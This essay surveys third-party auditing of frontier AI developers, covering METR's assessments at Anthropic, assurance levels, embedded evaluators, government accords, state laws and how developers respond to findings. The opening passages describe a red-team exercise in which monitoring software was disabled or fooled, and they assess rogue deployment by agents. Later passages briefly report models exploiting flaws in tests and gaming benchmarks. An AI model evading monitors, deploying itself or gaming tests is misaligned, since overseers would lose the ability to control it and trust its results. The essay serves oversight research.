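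To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher had planned these attacks in notes that the monitors couldn't see. According to METR, models at the time could reason at length only in writing, and monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attacks almost immediately. METR concluded that those models would find it very hard to beat the monitors.

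Putting the three parts together, METR judged that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. However, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Some of the evidence came from the companies' own statements, including that they had not intentionally trained their models to make their reasoning look legible. METR describes an inside test of monitoring only at Anthropic, so its conclusions about the other three companies depend more on what those companies told it.

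METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model at its public release. The exercise supports this, because the danger depended as much on what the monitors could read as on the model.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the second exercise, METR asked whether AI was speeding up AI research, which could give people less time to prepare for each new capability. Its team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, was at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

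The main measurement used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on this index from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had improved since.

| Analysis | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

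The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers chance but not the choice of analysis. Some of the other analyses gave a ratio as low as 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR offers two explanations for the lower ratio it gets when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3.

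METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but the 80% figure is a judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be weak evidence about messier work.

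Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it was leaving out. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

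METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks and publicly disagreed with them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

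For that review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. Both reviews carry METR's name and cover parts of the same Anthropic report, so a reader who skipped the notes on access could easily give them equal weight.

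### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale to show such differences. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can provide. Brundage and colleagues count a developer as "frontier" if its models are no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors mainly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
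| AAL-2 | Auditors spend months with non-public information, interview staff and assess risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-2 audit would therefore still depend partly on the company's honesty, but it would give auditors far more access than most outside evaluators have had. METR's second exercise had some features of such an audit, including staff interviews, private data and a stay of nearly three months. But it studied one kind of risk, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors as a group to cover four: misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

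They also want rules that more established kinds of audit already have. People moving between auditing and the AI industry would face a cooling-off period, and standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board oversees the accountants who audit public companies. Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out these audits, so they stand to gain from demand for them, but they also have experience of what goes wrong without such rules.

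While an assurance level describes a whole audit, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers how to report a single test. It recommends that evaluators state whether the test supports a claim about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models. It also recommends describing the model's "harness", the software that gives it tools, memory and chances to retry.

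A weak test setup can make a capable model look safe. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators present a score that is still rising with budget as a lower limit on the model's ability.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then read its apparent successes and found that some came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

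A company setting expectations for people who test its own products is normally a reason for caution, but much of OpenAI's advice would make its models look more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. The larger limitation is that the playbook doesn't settle how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, which was one of METR's three questions in February. OpenAI presents outside tests as a supplement to a developer's own work, and its guidance doesn't cover whether the company is run safely.

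### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to providing this access whether or not its competitors did.

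Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators could observe a model's development, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. Accenture, a consultancy, will test models and safeguards, and the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. By mid-October, Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

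Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

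There are reasonable replies to the charge of capture. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in its reviews. The terms of access have also improved since Gyges wrote. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six METR staff now in its offices, although according to EconoTimes the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

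A developer still has power over an embedded evaluator. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it chose, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. This gives an evaluator a reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if nobody threatens it. The factory auditors in Gujarat became more honest when plants could no longer choose them, but embedding leaves that choice with the developer.

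The objection to redaction is more complicated because some secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic wants the public to rely on evaluators' conclusions much as shareholders rely on a financial audit without seeing the company's invoices. But shareholders know which accounting rules the auditor applied. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is losing control of AI. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to test, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark might only mean that the model learned to game it during training.

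Cotra's argument suggests that redaction does more harm than Anthropic implies. The public can trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence when experts agree on the method, but otherwise other researchers need the evidence to find out whether the method works. METR's estimate of 80% is an example, since it depends on judgement and most of the best evidence is secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, and in some cases regulators, and a shorter one to the public. That would let more people check the reasoning, but outside researchers still couldn't improve the methods.

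### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

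The accord had no dates until the White House published deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
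| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is complying |

The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no date by which an auditor must finish. The deadlines also come with no audit criteria, minimum level of access or duty to publish. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31 and giving it a narrow task. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditor will arrive a month before the company needs to have any minimum standards to audit. Each company will choose its auditor and write its own standards, so the accord currently resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat more than the one that replaced it.

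The deadlines could still be useful. A company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor will find it harder to refuse one, and the accord suggests that laws might later require these steps.

### State and European rules

Some states have started to write laws on outside audits, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, goes furthest. It requires frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publication of the results. Developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it annually, so auditors can compare the company's conduct with its plan.

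California has focused on regulating auditors. One law, SB 813, has a state agency bring together working groups to develop standards for them. Another, AB 1405, creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Audits of developers would benefit from both a legal requirement, which Illinois has, and the rules California is developing on who may conduct them and to what standard.

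In Europe, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to using qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as their own testers when a model might pose serious risks across society. The two main exceptions let a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception may matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. The code requires only tests of the model, whereas METR's two exercises examined what companies did with their models internally.

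The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that outside assessment still faces unsolved technical problems as well as policy ones. Assessors struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to, and they disagree about which risks matter most. A law that guarantees access and sets a publication date would not give assessors the methods they still lack.

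### Auditing what staff understand

A developer's staff may also lose track of what their own AI systems produce. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper proposes auditing the people responsible for the work by asking them to explain it.

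The auditors would first spend enough time inside the company to learn how its systems work. They would then follow its research and choose pieces of work to examine, such as a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. They would pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as little evidence of human review. The team that did the work would get only short notice, so that its members couldn't learn the answers beforehand.

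The team would explain its work in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a doctoral oral exam, without using AI to generate answers. For each important question, at least one member would need to give a good answer. The team would need to understand the design, software and process thoroughly, and know the results well. It would not have to explain model behavior that the whole field can't explain.

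A team could pass, pass on the condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work, including for internal use, until the team had fixed the problem. Repeated failures could lead the company to withdraw earlier releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, and the company could not punish individuals for a poor result.

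Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. The method is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding a single dangerous gap. Even after 17 passes in a row, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%.

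There is still little evidence that understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code and that people write fewer review comments per line. This could mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that the code needs fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, which suggests that the prospect of an audit could itself help.

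The proposal is a useful addition to METR's kind of assessment because a company can run good tests on a model that none of its staff properly understand. But an honest researcher could explain every part of an experiment and still miss sabotage in one altered line. The audits would also need outsiders with technical expertise, months of access and a way to stop a release, which frontier developers have only begun to allow.

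## What happens after an audit finds a problem

Few audits can delay a release until someone fixes the problem, although the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would do so. Usually the company itself decides whether to repair the system, dispute the result, withdraw the product or say nothing.

A company is more likely to fix a problem if it can confirm the problem and knows what to change. The maker of the health score found the same bias in its own data, and the researchers could suggest predicting illness as well as cost to fix it. A company is more likely to dispute an audit when the criteria are vague or the remedy would drive customers away. Pornhub, for example, rejected its auditor's advice to verify ages across the whole site.

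Withdrawal is easiest when an organisation can manage without the system. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check because it was still a pilot and caseworkers could take over again. A company with a product on the market may need public pressure to withdraw it. IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year. Both decisions came during mass protests against racism in the United States, two years after the Gender Shades audit exposed errors in IBM's software.

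When few people know about a finding and the company doesn't have to respond, its easiest option is to say nothing. Evaluators of unreleased AI models also have a reason not to press for a response, because they need the company's permission to test its next model. "You have to stay on their good side," one interviewee says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

### Testing the face-analysis companies again

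The most direct way to find out whether a company fixed a problem is to repeat the test. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) did this for the products tested in *Gender Shades*. The original researchers had sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three companies' current software. They also tested software from two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

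The table shows the share of faces that each program misclassified.

| | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | – | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | – | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, far more than for any other group. The two companies the first audit had not named did about as well overall as the named companies had in 2017.

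The audit probably contributed. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their updates, and the improvements were largest for the group it had singled out. Naming several competitors at once may also have helped, since none would want to be the only one that had not improved.

But the comparison doesn't prove that naming the companies caused the repairs. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. If Amazon's software had misclassified half of the darker-skinned women in 2017, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft's did. Microsoft might also have improved without the audit. ITPro Today reported in 2018 that when Buolamwini asked the company about her findings, it replied that it had already taken steps.

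The researchers did not choose the extra companies at random either. They picked Amazon after learning that police were using its software. They picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, so it knew about the problem even though that audit had not named it. A stronger study would have tested many companies at the start, publicly named a random half and tested them all again later.

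IBM also measured the repair differently from Raji and Buolamwini. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own re-creation of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17% in the second test. Without that independent test, the public would have had only IBM's figure, which counted only answers the software gave with at least 99% confidence and so left out many of the hardest faces.

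### How frontier developers respond

Stephen Casper and three colleagues have since looked for public responses to a much larger set of findings, without retesting the products. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), covers 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports on frontier models. Government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026.

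Most of those findings did not call for a repair. The researchers kept 211 that rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard as the developers' own safety policies define it. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a response that passed all of these tests:

- The company had taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access.
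- The step was in proportion to the risk.
- The company had described the step publicly.
- The company had explicitly linked it to the outside finding.

They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the larger group of 211, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

The 86% can include problems that developers fixed without publicly mentioning the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice when asked in Swahili. The study counts no response if the developer retrains the model and tells nobody, or if it announces better safeguards for Swahili without mentioning the evaluator. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have responded to 57% of the 179 findings instead of 14%.

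Developers may have good reason to keep a repair quiet, because a detailed description could help someone get around it. Those who received findings in the summer of 2026 also had little time to respond before the study came out. But a response the study counted may not have fixed the problem. The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can rarely tell what happened to a finding, but weak evidence of how many flaws remain.

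Repeating the original tests on newer models would reveal more, but evaluators need access to the version in use and time to test it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly run tests to verify that GPT-5.5's final configuration was effective, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it was.

### What an audit report needs to contain

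Nobody can repeat a test, or judge whether a company's reply is adequate, without knowing what the auditors did. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany every evaluation. The format draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. Throughout the summary, auditors would justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work.

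Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. For each topic, they gave a report 0 if it left the topic out, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. The middle column shows how each topic applies to the bank's loan tool.

| Topic | What the loan tool's auditors might report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
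| Who the auditors are | Their experience with credit scoring | 0.75 |
| What they tested | The version in use in February, and which changes would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | How they calculated the impact ratio, and why that measure suits the question | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Which records and staff they could consult, and for how long | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the bank chose them, and who paid | 0.15 |
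| Review | Who checked the report, and where readers can send corrections | 1.10 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports had no information on how the organisation had chosen or paid the testers, so readers could not check for the conflict of interest that had distorted the Gujarat audits.

The scores measure only what a report discloses, so auditors could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed their work. Many of the 20 documents were also developers' accounts of their own tests, and the writers may have thought it obvious who had paid. Outside evaluators have changed their practice since then. For example, METR's 2026 reports describe its access and payment terms.

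An audit card helps readers decide how far to trust a finding, but the engineers who have to fix the problem need more practical details, such as the exact inputs that caused the failure and how often it occurred. The report should also specify who should act and by when, since Birhane and colleagues found that audits led to change when auditors made specific demands of people with the power to meet them.

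### Reporting flaws safely

Researchers and ordinary users find many flaws outside formal audits. They may have nobody to report a flaw to, and may risk losing their accounts by investigating.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading AI companies prohibited outsiders from testing for most sensitive flaws in their terms of service. For instance, a tester has to ask a chatbot for help with fraud to find out whether it will give it, and this looks the same as an attempt at fraud. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers responded by choosing safer topics or sharing their results only with friends. The evidence for these responses comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, which show that the problem exists but don't measure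 how common it is.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to take legal action over research done in good faith and in line with its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also agree not to suspend the researcher's account for such research.

The obvious danger is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Either would also stop a company from favouring researchers it likes, which they consider a weakness of companies' own access programmes.

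Security researchers already have some protection of this kind. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy covers research into security flaws, which may not include testing whether a chatbot is racist or encourages self-harm. It also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

A tester who finds a problem must work out where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked for the model's name but not for the version or how the tester had accessed it. A developer may need both to reproduce the problem, because the same model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's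 product.

There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. If a trick works on four companies' chatbots, the person who found it has to report it to each company separately, or some of them may never hear about it.

FLARE-AI is a single open-source form meant to solve this. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. Anyone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Other reporters must fill in only six fields but can fill in many more. The software turns the answers into a standard report and, if the reporter agrees, sends it to every developer, agency and database concerned.

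The researchers consulted 49 experts while building the form, and some security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Even when it gets a report to the right people, they may not respond.

### A duty to respond

Aviation has had such duties for decades. The table compares rules in the United States with the usual practice for frontier AI.

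| | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and must give reasons for any refusal | Developers can usually ignore an outside finding |
| Power to order repairs | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can forbid flights until an aircraft's owner makes a repair | Developers usually decide whether and when to make repairs |
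| Public register | Anyone can look up the board's recommendations and the replies | Public databases list incidents, but often not what the developer did |
| Protection for people who report | NASA collects confidential reports, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations reported promptly | Protection depends on each company's terms |

The duty to respond would do the most to resolve the uncertainty in the Belfer Center's figures. By a fixed date, a developer would have to state either which version repaired a flaw or why it would not repair it, though it could withhold details that might help an attacker. A public register would then let anyone count the unanswered findings, and an evaluator could repeat the test on the repaired version.

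Belfer Center researchers draw on examples from food, medicines, energy and finance, and conclude that formal rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers' responses more consistent. GovAI suggests that evaluators working inside a company could publish any unresolved disagreements alongside their findings. Under this proposal, the company could redact security secrets, for example, but could not redact a finding just because it disliked it.

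Even a prompt and binding response can be inadequate. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA quickly ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The software that had pushed the plane's nose down stayed in use, and a second aircraft crashed less than five months later. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash, and the FAA required new software before the planes could fly again.

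Repairs to AI models are harder to verify than repairs to aircraft. A developer may have corrected only the model's answers to the prompts in the report, so evaluators would need to try new prompts as well. The flaw may also return in the next version, so they would need to repeat old tests after every major update. Developers may have no complete fix for some flaws, such as a tendency to flatter users. A useful response to the audit would then say what the developer has tried, how often the problem still occurs, and which uses it has restricted in the meantime.
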